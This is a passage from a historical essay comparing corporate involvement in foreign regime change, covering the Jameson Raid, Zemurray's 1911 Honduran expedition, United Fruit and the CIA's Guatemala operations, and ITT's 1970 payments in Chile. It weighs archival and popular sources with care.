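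The Cape committee had been blunter about Rhodes than the Commons committee was. It found that, as controller of three great companies, he "directed and controlled the combination" that made the raid possible. According to the Dutch text of its report, held by the digital library DBNL, people outside the Transvaal had largely financed and organised the movement, and "certain" directors and officials of the company were active in it throughout. These included Rhodes, his fellow director Alfred Beit and Jameson. The evidence is therefore strong against the men who ran the company in Africa and weaker against the board in London.

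In July 1896 an MP asked Chamberlain to consider suspending the company's charter, citing a Reuters telegram about the Cape committee's findings. According to the telegram, the committee had found that the company supplied all the funds and that its London office knew. Chamberlain answered, according to Hansard, that the telegram seemed to contain an error. The company kept its charter and went on governing Rhodesia for more than 25 years.

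### Zemurray and the customs treaty

The sources for Honduras are much more uneven. American diplomatic papers document the loan treaty, the rebellion and the peace settlement, but most of what people repeat about Zemurray comes from popular biography, including Kinzer's *The ousting of the president of Honduras, 1911* (2016), an excerpt from a popular history of American regime change.

In Kinzer's account, Zemurray left what is now Moldova as a boy and reached Alabama at fifteen. Sailors in Mobile were throwing overripe bananas into the sea, and he made his first money by buying them and rushing them to inland towns. Later he borrowed half a million dollars, some of it at 50% interest, and bought 15,000 acres in Honduras. His business became known as the Cuyamel Fruit Company. He disliked paying Honduran taxes, but President Dávila insisted on them and also wanted to limit how much land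 foreigners could own.

Dávila's government was also negotiating a loan that would have put its customs houses under American supervision. Philander Knox, the US Secretary of State, explained the scheme in *Statement of the Secretary of State before the Senate* (1911). Honduras owed about $125 million, including more than 40 years of unpaid interest, and had annual revenue of about $1.65 million. American banks would buy $7.5 million of new bonds at 88% of face value, raising $6.6 million. About $4 million of this would buy out the foreign bondholders. Another $2.1 million would settle the internal debt and American claims and improve the railway inland from Puerto Cortés.

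Interest and repayments would come to $450,000 a year, nearly 60% of the customs revenue in Knox's latest figures. The treaty therefore pledged the customs to the lenders. It required Honduras to appoint a customs receiver from a list that the US president had approved and barred the country from changing its duties without American consent.

This was a serious threat to a planter who imported his rails, tools and supplies. A Honduran president could no longer have exempted him from duty, and the planter would have had little influence over the collector. The railway in the scheme also ran through some of the best banana land in Central America, and the bankers' contract would have put the line under expert management. Fortune (2024), another popular retelling, describes Zemurray as eager to stop the treaty. Knox's statement shows why he might have been, though it does not mention him.

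### The voyage of the Hornet

Zemurray needed a Honduran to replace Dávila. Manuel Bonilla had been president until 1907 and wanted to return. Kinzer quotes a letter from the spring of 1910 in which Bonilla said he would not take up arms without the help of "El Amigo" (the friend), whom Kinzer identifies as Zemurray. Bonilla may have had other patrons in mind too. In a telegram that the State Department published, Dávila had warned that Bonilla was in Guatemala, at the disposal of its president and ready to invade.

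Zemurray hired Lee Christmas, an American mercenary who had run the Honduran police under Bonilla, as commander. He also arranged the purchase of the Hornet, an old US Navy gunboat, and hid rifles and ammunition on an island in the Gulf of Mexico. Federal inspectors in New Orleans searched the ship and found food, 200 tons of coal and twenty men, so they had to let it sail. It waited outside the three-mile limit for its weapons and its leaders.

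All of this is Kinzer's account, and some of the story has clearly been embellished in retelling. In the best-known scene, the leaders slip away from the Secret Service after a night in a New Orleans brothel, and Christmas jokes about going from there to a White House. Fortune and Kinzer word the joke differently and disagree on whether three or four men were there.

Contemporary records confirm the expedition but offer much less evidence of who paid for it. *General Bonilla Indicted*, a press report in Utah Digital Newspapers, says a federal grand jury in New Orleans indicted Bonilla, Christmas and two other men over the Hornet, but not Zemurray. In April, *The Honduras Revolution* (1911), a brief item in New Zealand's Dominion newspaper, reported action against the ship's master and its owner for helping to fit it out, but named neither man. Zemurray's part is widely accepted and is consistent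 with his later rewards, but the case for calling this a corporate expedition rests on weaker sources than the case against Rhodes.

The rebels took the island of Roatán on New Year's Eve after its garrison fired a single shot. They captured the port of Trujillo at about the time Honduras's minister in Washington signed the loan treaty, on 10 January 1911. The US Navy then seized the Hornet. Kinzer attributes the order to Captain George Cooper of the Marietta, but *Can't Fool with Americans*, a newspaper report from the time in Utah Digital Newspapers, credits Commander Archibald Davis of the Tacoma and says Bonilla defied him for two hours. The newspaper report is probably more reliable because it was written closer to the event.

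Losing the ship did not stop the rebels, who were already ashore. On 25 January they took La Ceiba, the main town on the coast, in a battle that killed the government's commander. Kinzer says Cooper had declared the town a neutral zone, which kept government troops from defending it from inside. Two days later the American minister in the capital relayed news that Bonilla's supporters had also taken San Marcos de Colón (State Department, *The American Minister to the Secretary of State*, 1911). That town is near the Nicaraguan border, on the opposite side of the country, where the Hornet could not have landed anyone.

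### The settlement on the Tacoma

Dávila asked the United States to intervene on 28 January. According to the chronology in the University of Central Arkansas' *Honduras (1902-present)*, President William Taft called for a ceasefire on 31 January and both sides accepted one on 8 February, after some 1,000 deaths. Meanwhile the Honduran Congress had rejected the loan treaty, by 33 votes to 5 according to Country Studies and by 32 to 4 according to Kinzer.

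Peace talks chaired by an American diplomat, Thomas Dawson, opened on the warship Tacoma on 21 February. The State Department's *Extract from the minutes of the peace conference held at Puerto Cortes* (1911) gives the terms. A provisional president would divide the cabinet equally between the two sides and offer an amnesty, and the country would vote in October. The delegates had six candidates for provisional president and repeatedly asked Dawson for his opinion. He chose Francisco Bertrand. Dávila accepted the arrangement on 4 March and left office later that month. Bonilla won the October election and became president in February 1912.

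In Kinzer's account, by contrast, Dawson and Christmas met on the Marietta and agreed that a provisional president would serve for a year and then make way for Bonilla. They may have talked privately, but the minutes do not list Christmas among the commissioners, and the agreement promised Bonilla only a fair election. Dávila's departure is awkward to classify because it followed legal forms, with a resignation and a vote in Congress, but he did not go freely, since he was losing a war.

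One clause, which may have mattered a great deal to Zemurray, required the provisional government and its elected successor to "recognize and pay the debts of the Government and of the Revolution". Anyone who had lent Bonilla money for the rebellion could therefore ask the Honduran state to repay it. Kinzer reports that Bonilla, once president, let Zemurray raise a $500,000 loan in the government's name to cover what Zemurray said the revolution had cost him. The minutes do not name Zemurray, but they make Kinzer's account easier to believe.

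According to Kinzer, Bonilla also gave Zemurray two land grants totaling 20,000 hectares and a permit to import duty-free whatever his businesses needed. The customs treaty would have ruled out that permit. Zemurray later ran the United Fruit Company.

### Working against Washington

The US government had instead wanted a loan treaty with Honduras. Taft's message asking the Senate to approve it, the State Department's *Message from the President of the United States transmitting a Loan Convention* (1911), reached the senators on 26 January, the day after La Ceiba fell. In May, with Dávila gone, Knox was still urging them to approve the treaty, saying that the policy would help "to destroy the industry of the soldier of fortune". Zemurray had just hired soldiers of fortune. The Senate never approved the treaty.

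Kinzer argues that Washington had quietly come to favor Bonilla because it distrusted Dávila as a Liberal and doubted his commitment to the loan. His main evidence is a dispatch in which Captain Cooper reported Christmas's claim that the State Department knew of the plans in advance and had "practically encouraged" them. Cooper received no denial from Washington, but that is weak evidence that it ordered the expedition. Christmas also had a strong motive to claim official support, since he was speaking to a naval officer who could arrest him.

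The handling of the prosecutions is better evidence. In April, Taft had the charges against Bonilla dropped. Under the same instruction, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the American Minister* (1911), the indictment was to stand against the American citizens involved. Kinzer says the prosecutor soon dropped the case against Christmas as well. It seems more likely that the US government made peace with Bonilla after he won than that it had chosen him in advance.

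Zemurray's expedition is therefore evidence against the view that companies in these cases were only instruments of their home governments. He was able to start the war without American approval, even though the US Navy seized the ship he had paid for and federal prosecutors charged the men he had backed. He did need American mediation to turn partial military success into a change of president.

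### Why one expedition worked

Unlike Jameson, Bonilla had a following. The peace terms list revolutionary forces on the north coast, in the inland departments of Yoro and Olancho, and around Danlí in the south-east. Zemurray's money and Christmas's machine gun helped start a rebellion that many Hondurans were willing to join. Bonilla was also a former president who could take over the government. The Transvaal plotters had no comparable replacement for Kruger, and the people they counted on had more to lose than most revolutionaries.

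The attitude of the home government seems to have mattered less. Both governments disowned the expeditions in public, and British officials probably gave Jameson more help beforehand than American officials gave Bonilla, yet Jameson lost. The American intervention helped Bonilla mainly because the ceasefire came in February, when the rebels were already ahead, and so protected their gains.

The Transvaal was also much stronger than Honduras. It had gold revenue and thousands of armed farmers who could ride out at short notice. Honduras had 57 miles of railway and spent about $600,000 a year on its military, not much more than the $500,000 that Zemurray supposedly claimed for the revolution, though he may have inflated that figure. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, and Dávila might have fallen without Zemurray, since Honduras had by Knox's count been through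 seven revolutions in fifteen years.

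## Guatemala, 1954: United Fruit and the CIA

Zemurray, who had gone to war in Honduras without the US government's approval, sold his banana business to United Fruit around 1930. Forty years after the Honduran expedition, United Fruit and the US government both wanted Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, removed, and the CIA provided most of the money, weapons and planning for the overthrow.

United Fruit's part is harder to follow than the CIA's. In 1983 the State Department published a volume of documents on Guatemala that left out the CIA's role. Critics objected, and in 1991 Congress passed a law requiring fuller disclosure. This eventually led to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952-1954. Guatemala* (2003), which prints 287 documents, most of them from CIA files. Reviewers made small cuts in 190 of these, mostly to names and places. The missing names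 seem to include several private go-betweens, so readers can often tell that a businessman was present but not who he was.

### Land, railway and port

United Fruit dominated Guatemala's banana production and was the country's largest employer after the government. It also controlled the International Railways of Central America, the country's only effective system of internal transport, according to a US intelligence estimate of March 1952 published by the State Department. The company's ships carried nearly all of Guatemala's overseas trade, and it controlled the docks. Jorge Ubico, the dictator who ruled from 1931 to 1944, had released the company from a promise to build a Pacific port, so bananas from its Pacific plantations crossed the country on its railway to Puerto Barrios, on the Atlantic side.

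United Fruit could not move its holdings out of the country, which gave the government leverage over the company. Guatemalan governments began to use that leverage after a revolution ended the dictatorship in 1944. A 1947 labour law implicitly targeted United Fruit. In September 1951, storms flattened the company's main plantation. The company demanded a guarantee against higher labour costs before it would replant, and it suspended about 4,000 of the plantation's 7,000 workers. A labour court ordered it to take them back with pay. When the company refused, the authorities seized some of its property to cover the wages, and the company threatened to leave Guatemala.

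The American analysts doubted that either side wanted this. They thought the government would rather keep the company in the country on the government's terms, and that the company wanted to save its investment. The railway came under similar pressure. Leddy, the State Department official responsible for Central America, reported that the Guatemalan authorities had frozen its property over a $3.5 million tax claim, then released it while the courts considered the case.

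### Decree 900 and the price of land

About 2% of Guatemalans controlled more than 72% of the arable land, and owners cultivated less than 12% of all private land. Árbenz, an army officer who had helped lead the 1944 revolution, took office in March 1951 after campaigning on land reform. He drew up the reform law with the help of Guatemala's small Communist party and issued it as Decree 900 on 17 June 1952.

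The decree let the government take only idle land from estates of more than 223 acres and redistribute it. The government compensated owners with 25-year bonds that paid 3% interest, basing the amount on the value the owners had declared for tax. About 500,000 people eventually benefited.

United Fruit kept far more idle land than anyone else. In March 1953 the government took about 210,000 acres of the company's land on the Pacific side, and in August it ordered the expropriation of another 174,000 acres in the company's Atlantic division. The dispute over compensation was mostly about the Pacific land. The Foreign Service Journal (2004), a magazine for American diplomats, puts the compensation at $600,000 and says the company had declared low values to avoid taxes. In April 1954 the US State Department claimed almost $15.9 million on the company's behalf.

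| Pacific land, about 210,000 acres | Total | Per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Value the company declared for tax | about $600,000 | about $3 |
| Compensation Guatemala offered, in bonds | about $600,000 | about $3 |
| Compensation the US government claimed | $15.9 million | about $75 |

The claim was about 26 times the offer. The offer was also worth less than its face value, because a 3% bond is worth less when other borrowers pay more. If investors wanted 6% a year from a government like Guatemala's, a $600,000 bond that paid interest annually and repaid the principal at the end of its term would have been worth about $370,000 on the day the company received it.

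Each side's valuation suited its own interests. If the land was worth $75 an acre, United Fruit had been paying tax on about 4% of its value, and if it was worth $3, the company was asking 25 times the value of scrub and forest. In its defence, the company had made its declarations before anyone proposed to buy land at those prices. It could also argue that a banana company needs spare land because storms and soil disease force it to abandon old plantations and clear new ones.

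Greenberg, United Fruit's acting manager in Guatemala, told the US embassy that the 174,000 acres covered by the Atlantic order consisted of 138,000 acres of forest, 25,000 of abandoned banana land and 10,000 occupied by squatters, plus 158 acres leased to independent growers. The company would keep 89,000 acres there, including 4,000 planted with bananas. On these figures, the government was taking two-thirds of the division's land but almost none of its working plantations. Greenberg's complaint was about the future: he said that the forest left to the company was too rugged for bananas and the rest was too scattered for large-scale development.

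Guatemala did not dispute that it owed United Fruit some compensation, and the United States could press the company's claim without denying Guatemala's right to take land. To that extent, the quarrel was a fairly ordinary one between a company and its host government. United Fruit's support for a man who was planning a coup made it unusual, and that support had apparently begun before Decree 900 became law.

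### Lobbyists and friends in Washington

United Fruit ran a long publicity campaign in the United States. It hired Edward Bernays, one of the founders of public relations, who arranged for American journalists to visit Guatemala and see the Communist threat as the company saw it. Such publicity can make it easier to win public support at home for removing a government, but conducting it is not the same as asking for the government to be overthrown.

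The company also had the help of Thomas Corcoran, a Washington lawyer and lobbyist. In April 1952 Corcoran tried to persuade a Catholic official, Monsignor Carroll, to send young American missionaries to Guatemala to counter Communism. Carroll said he needed them at home. Corcoran reported the conversation to the CIA, which suggests that he and the agency already thought they were working on the same problem.

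Other American investors may have complained to officials as well. In March 1953 Allen Dulles, the new director of the CIA, wrote that two Americans with large interests in Guatemala had come to see him. They complained that the embassy did nothing to protect American property. They had already talked to Herbert Hoover, the former president, and to Lewis Strauss, a banker and former atomic energy commissioner, who urged Dulles to see them. They had also briefed Vice-President Richard Nixon. In the same memorandum Dulles suggested several ways to put pressure on Guatemala, including a law allowing extra duties on imports from countries that took American property without proper compensation. He did not name the visitors. They may have come from United Fruit, but other American companies in Guatemala had similar complaints.

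The company's personal ties to the government are the most famous part of the story. The Foreign Service Journal says that Allen Dulles and his brother John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State from January 1953, both owned United Fruit stock. Walter Bedell Smith, who ran the CIA in 1952 and then became John Foster Dulles's deputy, joined the company's board after he left government. As with Union Minière, such ties are not acts by the company. Allen Dulles's actions are better evidence than his stock ownership. In 1952 he tried to make United Fruit's side pay for its own revolution.

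### PBFORTUNE, 1952

PBFORTUNE was the CIA's code name for its first plan to arm a revolt against Árbenz. An internal CIA summary from October 1952 traces the project to a request that Corcoran and another man, whose name is redacted, made to Bedell Smith before 12 March that year. They asked him to help the movement led by Carlos Castillo Armas and Juan Córdova Cerna.

Castillo Armas, a former director of Guatemala's military academy, had attacked an army base in November 1950, been wounded and imprisoned, then escaped and gone to Honduras. Córdova Cerna, the revolt's second leader, was United Fruit's lawyer in Guatemala. Corcoran, who was also a lawyer and lobbyist for the company, had asked the CIA to support the revolt. This is the strongest evidence against United Fruit, and it easily meets the definition of corporate backing if Corcoran was acting for his client.

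United Fruit may not have given the CIA the idea of a coup. CIA officers had been meeting about Guatemala since November 1951. In January 1952, the head of the agency's Latin American division passed on a report that United Fruit had offered Castillo Armas aid. He added that American oil promoters might be paying for a rival group of exiles in Mexico. That month, CIA headquarters was already compiling a list of leading Communists whom a new government would want to "eliminate immediately" after a coup.

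Anastasio Somoza, the dictator of Nicaragua, also pushed for action against Guatemala. On an unofficial visit to Washington in the spring of 1952, he told President Harry Truman's aides that he and Castillo Armas could deal with Guatemala if somebody gave them the weapons. According to the State Department's editors, the rebels had money from Nicaragua, the Dominican Republic and United Fruit. The editors cite the CIA's own account of the operation, by the historian Nick Cullather, which was published commercially in *Secret History* (Cullather and Gleijeses, 1999).

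By July a CIA officer had worked out that the revolt would need $225,000, weapons, and transport by air and sea. The rebels would return the weapons and repay the money if they won. On 15 July Allen Dulles, then deputy director, and Stuart Hedden, the CIA's inspector general, discussed the funding with a visitor whom Hedden called "T" in his note. They told him that the agency favoured "a change of management" but that his clients should pay, because their interests were at stake.

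T said his clients faced legal obstacles to putting up money in advance, and asked whether the CIA would lend it. Dulles and Hedden avoided the question. T also knew of a group that had enough cash if it could get the weapons on credit, and he arranged to bring his clients to New York to see whether they could join forces with it. T was probably Corcoran, and the clients were probably United Fruit, since no other company is known to have been this close to the plot. Neither name appears in the note.

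It is unclear who in the US government had approved this. Several officials later recalled that Truman authorised it after hearing a favourable report from a military aide, without telling the State Department. The CIA's notes, however, describe a meeting on 10 July at which its officers asked the State Department whether it would like a different government in Guatemala, whether it would oppose one that came to power by force, and whether it wanted the CIA to bring about a change of government. A CIA officer recorded that the department answered yes to the first question, no to the second, and something that sounded like yes to the third.

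Bedell Smith approved the supply of arms on 9 September. Somoza promised an assembly area, landing craft and bombers. Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, offered arms, aircraft, men and money, but his agent asked for four Dominican exiles in Guatemala to be killed in return. Castillo Armas replied that his men could do it on the day of the attack but not before, because earlier killings would give the plan away.

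According to the historian Piero Gleijeses, United Fruit lent the CIA one of its freighters, which was loaded in New Orleans with weapons disguised as agricultural machinery. But the conspirators were bad at keeping secrets. Somoza's son asked Edward Miller, the senior State Department official for Latin America, where the machinery was, and the Nicaraguan and Dominican ambassadors raised the plan with Miller's deputy.

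On the afternoon of 8 October the State Department called off the operation. Miller remembered telling the CIA in July that supplying arms was too risky, though he had not objected to supplying money. He had also argued that the government had to protect a large American company almost as carefully as itself, because Latin Americans would not distinguish between the two. His colleagues were surprised that somebody was "again mixing up in a Central American revolution", and warned the CIA not to use that party as a go-between. The reviewers cut the party's name, but United Fruit would fit, given what Zemurray had done in Honduras.

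That night CIA officers met to save what they could. One man at the meeting, whose initials the reviewers also removed, was sure he could "re-route his ship" to a place the agency controlled. The words "his ship" support Gleijeses's account, since CIA officers did not own freighters. The weapons went into storage in Panama. The next morning Bedell Smith approved $15,000 to keep Castillo Armas's men together for a few weeks.

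United Fruit and its associates therefore seem to have contributed a request, some of the money, a ship and a lawyer, but they could not give the operation permission to proceed. Zemurray had gone ahead alone in 1911, but the company did not do so once the State Department refused permission, although Castillo Armas was ready and Somoza and Trujillo were still willing to help.

### The CIA tries again

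Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and his government was more willing to act. On 12 August the Psychological Strategy Board, a committee that coordinated covert action, authorised the CIA to remove Árbenz. The agency called the operation PBSUCCESS and set aside $3 million, more than thirteen times PBFORTUNE's planned cost. The board gave the CIA the main responsibility and the right to call on other departments. Bedell Smith, now at the State Department, told CIA officers to avoid the department's Latin American staff and deal only with him or two people he had chosen.

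United Fruit learned of the 174,000-acre expropriation that same day. The embassy's telegram about it left Guatemala City at six in the evening, so the order can hardly have prompted the board's decision. The earlier Pacific expropriation and the company's complaints over the previous two years could have influenced the decision.

A paper drafted in the State Department a week later warned against a covert overthrow, which might do as much damage as an open invasion if the world found out about it. The paper called such an attempt "a Czechoslovakia in reverse", a reference to the Communist takeover there in 1948.

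CIA planners were not very impressed with the people they had inherited either. Castillo Armas had a few hundred followers in Honduras. An ally inside Guatemala claimed that 53,000 anti-Communists were organised and waiting, but Hans Tofte, a CIA officer who reviewed the plan in September 1953, found no evidence of popular support and no useful underground. He thought Castillo Armas's untrained volunteers would face a much better army than they expected. According to an intelligence estimate from May, Guatemala's army of 6,000 could defeat any force that Nicaragua, Honduras and El Salvador might send against it, "so long as it remains united".

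The plan was aimed mainly at that last condition. The United States would give military aid to Guatemala's three neighbours, to isolate Guatemala and worry its officers, and would later withdraw its military missions from Guatemala. The CIA would try to persuade officers to change sides. The exiles would invade only after months of propaganda and pressure, and their main job would be to make the army choose a side.

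The CIA trained, armed and paid about 480 men under Castillo Armas. Somoza provided training bases in Nicaragua, and the invasion started from Honduras. On 1 May 1954 the agency began broadcasting from Nicaragua as a fake rebel radio station, a programme it called SHERWOOD. Another CIA operation planted Soviet weapons in Nicaragua to make it look as though Communists were smuggling arms. Guatemala then strengthened the American case by buying weapons from the Soviet bloc, partly because the United States would not sell it any.

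As far as anyone has shown, United Fruit had a smaller part in the 1954 coup than in PBFORTUNE. The Foreign Service Journal finds no proof that the company helped organise or carry out the coup. United Fruit still had connections to the people who did. A CIA plan of September 1953 mentions that Castillo Armas had received money from unnamed "private American interests", and Córdova Cerna led his political organisation. The State Department's *Index* to the documents also links Corcoran and United Fruit to a document from shortly before the invasion. Continued contact is therefore likely, but there is no sign that the operation depended on the company's money.

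By 1954 the company had also become something of an embarrassment. The previous September, Leddy had complained that 22 of 23 officials at a State Department meeting wanted to ignore hostile remarks by Guatemala's ambassador to avoid distracting from the expropriation dispute. But as Washington prepared to raise Guatemala with the Organization of American States, John Peurifoy, who had become US ambassador to Guatemala in November 1953, advised it to "play down fruit company problem for present and concentrate on Commie issue". He believed the Guatemalans were trying to persuade Latin America that the United States cared only about bananas.

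### The invasion and the army's choice

Castillo Armas crossed the border on 18 June 1954. His men did badly almost everywhere they met organised resistance. Government forces fought off their land attack on the railway town of Zacapa and their sea attack on Puerto Barrios. According to the historian Douglas Kraft, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, Árbenz knew how weak the rebels were and trusted the army to beat them.

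The CIA made up for the exiles' failures with propaganda and air attacks. It jammed Guatemalan radio and broadcast invented reports of a rebel army advancing on the capital. Its aircraft machine-gunned streets in Guatemala City and dropped small bombs, which did limited damage but frightened people. The CIA had found the planes and pilots and decided when they could fly, so this was effectively its own air force rather than the exiles'.

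Senior officers could see that Castillo Armas was losing, but Kraft writes that they began to fear an American invasion if the rebel incursion failed. Defeating the 480 exiles would then have led to a war with the United States, which Guatemala could not win. An officer could reach that conclusion without believing the CIA's radio reports or liking Castillo Armas.

The army eventually refused to fight. Árbenz tried to arm civilians to resist the invasion, but this also failed, and he resigned on 27 June, while Castillo Armas was still far from the capital. Guatemalan officers forced Árbenz out, under pressure from an operation that the CIA had designed to make them do it. A dataset that recorded only who directly removed him would therefore list the event as a military coup.

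Árbenz handed power to the army's chief of staff, Colonel Carlos Enrique Díaz, presumably hoping that an officer could keep Castillo Armas out and save some of the reforms. The Americans objected, and Peurifoy pressed for a government more hostile to the Communists. Díaz lost power within two days. Colonel Elfego Monzón took over and negotiated with Castillo Armas in El Salvador.

| 1954 | Who governed Guatemala |
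|---|---|
| 27–28 June | Díaz |
| 28–29 June | Díaz, José Ángel Sánchez and Monzón, as a junta |
| 29 June–3 July | Monzón, José Luis Cruz and Mauricio Dubois, as a junta |
| 3–8 July | An enlarged junta that included Monzón and Castillo Armas |
| 8 July–1 September | A junta headed by Castillo Armas |
| From 2 September | Castillo Armas, as president |

The exiles had not beaten the army, so Castillo Armas needed a deal with its officers to take office. He got good terms because the officers had already ruled out defeating him, which would have risked an American response. He then banned opposition parties, and his government imprisoned, tortured and executed opponents. Estimates of the number it killed in the first few months range from hundreds to five thousand. One of his guards assassinated him in 1957.

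### The land comes back and the government sues

Castillo Armas cancelled Decree 900, and United Fruit got back its expropriated land, which was worth far more to the company than the bonds Guatemala had offered as compensation. This ended the compensation dispute, and the company was again dealing with a government that wanted it to stay. But it did not regain everything it had under Ubico, because it accepted a tax on its profits in a new contract with the government.

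On 2 July 1954, five days after Árbenz resigned, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit under the antitrust laws for monopolising the banana trade. The case rested on some of the same facts that had angered Guatemalan nationalists. The company owned so much of the land, transport and shipping that competitors found it hard to get bananas to the American market.

The State Department's index lists both Eisenhower and Allen Dulles in a document on the antitrust suit. The documents run in date order, and this one falls between the middle of June and Árbenz's resignation. The president and the CIA director therefore knew about the suit while the operation was still under way, so the timing did not result from a failure of two departments to communicate. A later document on the suit lists Corcoran alongside two of the CIA officers who had worked on PBSUCCESS, so the company's lobbyist was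 evidently still in contact with the agency.

The company settled in 1958 with a consent decree, a court order that ends a case without a finding of guilt. The decree required it to turn part of its business into a competitor able to handle about a third of its banana imports, and to give up its stake in the Guatemalan railway. It had years to comply. In 1972 United Fruit's successor sold its remaining Guatemalan banana lands to Del Monte, another American fruit company.

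## Chile, 1970 to 1973: ITT's offers to the CIA and the fall of Allende

Unlike United Fruit, which had needed a lobbyist to reach the CIA, ITT had a former director of the agency, John McCone, on its board. He was still a CIA consultant. In 1970 the company used this connection in a failed attempt to keep Allende from becoming president. There is far less evidence about ITT's part in the coup of 11 September 1973.

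Most of what the public knows about ITT's actions comes from two Senate inquiries. A subcommittee investigated ITT in 1973. Two years later the Church Committee, led by Senator Frank Church, investigated the intelligence agencies, using CIA files and the minutes of secret meetings. Its staff report, *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), is the best single source on the money.

### What ITT stood to lose

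ITT had owned 70% of the Chilean Telephone Company since 1930. *ITT in Chile*, an article written about eighteen months into Allende's presidency, reports that the group had six Chilean affiliates, about 8,000 workers and investments of about $200 million. ITT ran the telephones, assembled equipment, printed directories and operated hotels. It had also agreed to a four-year, $140 million expansion of the telephone network, which it could not move out of the country.

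Allende, a Marxist from Chile's Socialist Party, said openly that he would bring the telephone company under Chilean ownership. He had come within three percentage points of winning in 1958, and in 1964 the CIA spent more than $2.6 million to help elect his opponent, Eduardo Frei. American businessmen in Chile offered another $1.5 million for that campaign, but the officials who supervised covert action refused it because they considered taking company money neither secure nor honourable. In 1970 McCone, who had run the CIA during the 1964 campaign, told Harold Geneen, ITT's chairman, about the government's spending and the companies' offer, so Geneen had reason to think Washington might act again.

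ITT's later offers are easy to understand given how much money it stood to lose. According to The Harvard Crimson (1974), ITT valued the telephone company at $153 million, while Allende's government offered $24 million. Spending $1 million to avoid a $129 million loss would have been worthwhile even if it reduced the chance of that loss by less than one percentage point. This calculation leaves out the consequences of getting caught, which turned out to be considerable.

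### Money for Alessandri

Allende's two main opponents in 1970 were Jorge Alessandri, a conservative former president backed by the National Party, and Radomiro Tomic, the candidate of Frei's Christian Democrats. In March the 40 Committee, the group of senior American officials that approved covert action, decided to run a propaganda campaign against Allende without supporting either opponent.

ITT did want to support a candidate. On 16 July Geneen met William Broe, who ran the CIA's operations in Latin America. Raymond Warren, who later held Broe's job, summarized the meeting for the agency's director in *Chile* (1978), a memorandum that the CIA released in 2022. Geneen asked whether the CIA would take money from ITT and other American companies and pass it to Alessandri. He thought the US government should get involved in the election because it had guaranteed an American investment in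 Chile. The CIA refused to handle the money but promised to look into how ITT could deliver it. In later meetings ITT offered $1 million, which the CIA also turned down.

The CIA refused ITT's offer, but its officers then helped the company make the payments itself, although the 40 Committee had decided that the US government should not do so. They vouched for a go-between who could get money to Alessandri, and they advised on a second channel, to the National Party, that used two of the agency's Chilean contacts. The US ambassador, Edward Korry, knew that the CIA was advising ITT about Alessandri but not that it was helping with the payments to the party.

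It is less clear whether ITT or the CIA made the first approach. Warren's memorandum calls it a myth that the CIA sought ITT's help, and traces the dialogue to a telephone call from McCone to Richard Helms, the CIA's director. But the Church Committee found that a CIA officer in Santiago had already told ITT's representatives that Alessandri could use money, and had suggested a go-between. ITT was evidently eager to pay, but the CIA officer seems to have raised the subject first.

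The committee's figures for the campaign are as follows. The Cuban figure is a CIA estimate.

| Source of money in the 1970 campaign | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | $800,000 to $1 million | Propaganda and other work against Allende |
| ITT | At least $350,000 | $250,000 for Alessandri's campaign, $100,000 for the National Party |
| Other American companies | About $350,000 | Alessandri's side |
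| Cuba | About $350,000 | Allende's campaign |
| Soviet Union | Unknown | Allende's campaign |

ITT's secret payments funded an election effort rather than the removal of a leader, and they did not succeed. On 4 September Allende came first with 36.3% of the vote, about 39,000 votes ahead of Alessandri. Because nobody had a majority, the Chilean Congress had to choose between the two on 24 October.

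Five days after the election, Geneen told McCone at a board meeting in New York that he would give as much as $1 million to any government plan to build a coalition against Allende in the Chilean Congress. McCone relayed the offer to Helms and to Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, but neither gave him an answer. The government had its own money for this purpose, which is one reason to doubt that ITT's money would have made much difference.

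### Agustín Edwards goes to Washington

Agustín Edwards, a Chilean businessman, got a much better hearing. He owned El Mercurio, the country's most important newspaper, along with other papers, banks and farming businesses. On 14 September he met Helms at a hotel in Washington. The official record of their talk, *Discussion of Chilean Political Situation* (1970), also lists Donald Kendall, the president of Pepsi-Cola and a friend of Nixon, and a participant whose name censors removed.

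Edwards later told a Chilean judge that nobody had discussed a coup. But *Agustín Edwards Eastman* (2017), by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that collects declassified documents, shows that more than half of the conversation concerned possible coup leaders and the timing of a military move. Edwards went through the navy's eleven admirals and counted eight as opponents of Allende. He also passed on senior officers' questions about whether the United States would recognise a government that took power by force and whether it would send the armed forces supplies.

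Edwards had breakfast with Kissinger and Kendall the next morning. He probably also saw Nixon, though he testified that he could not remember it. In 2017 the Archive still considered the meeting unproven. *Chile's Coup at 50* (2023), a set of documents, includes a White House schedule that lists a meeting between Nixon and Edwards at 9:15. Another record shows Nixon with Kissinger from 9:37 to 9:49, so the conversation may have started late and lasted only a few minutes.

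At 3:25 that afternoon, Nixon ordered Helms to stop Allende from taking power (National Security Archive, 2020). Helms later told the Senate he had the impression that Nixon called the meeting because Edwards was in town. This is the most direct link between any business owner and the decision to seek a coup, though it rests on Helms's impression, and the 40 Committee had already met twice about Chile that month. Edwards had in effect asked a foreign government to arrange a coup in his own country, which went well beyond anything ITT is known to have done by then.

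### The two tracks and the killing of General Schneider

For the next six weeks the US government worked against Allende in two ways, which officials called Track I and Track II.

Under Track I, the 40 Committee looked for a way to stop Allende that Frei, still president, would accept. The favoured idea was for Congress to elect Alessandri, who would resign at once so that Frei could stand in a new election. The committee set aside $250,000 for Korry to use on this, but he never spent it. The CIA also organised a press campaign, to which it attributed 726 articles, broadcasts and similar items. Frei refused to interfere with the constitutional process.

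Under Track II, Nixon ordered the CIA to bring about a military coup without telling the ambassador, the State Department, the Defense Department or the 40 Committee as a body. Helms's notes of the meeting include "Make the economy scream" and, as the California-Mexico Studies Center quotes them, "Full time job, best men we have". Between 5 and 20 October, CIA officers made 21 contacts with senior soldiers and police, and promised those willing to stage a coup US support before and after it. Korry could also encourage a coup under Track I, as long as Frei agreed, so by then the two efforts had the same aim.

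General René Schneider, the head of the army, was the main obstacle to a coup because he wanted the army to respect the constitution. The CIA knew that every group of plotters planned to begin by kidnapping him. Roberto Viaux, a retired general, led one group, and General Camilo Valenzuela led another. By mid-October officials in Washington thought that Viaux would fail. The CIA warned him not to act and, by its own account, broke off contact on 18 October. It gave Valenzuela's group tear gas grenades and three submachine guns.

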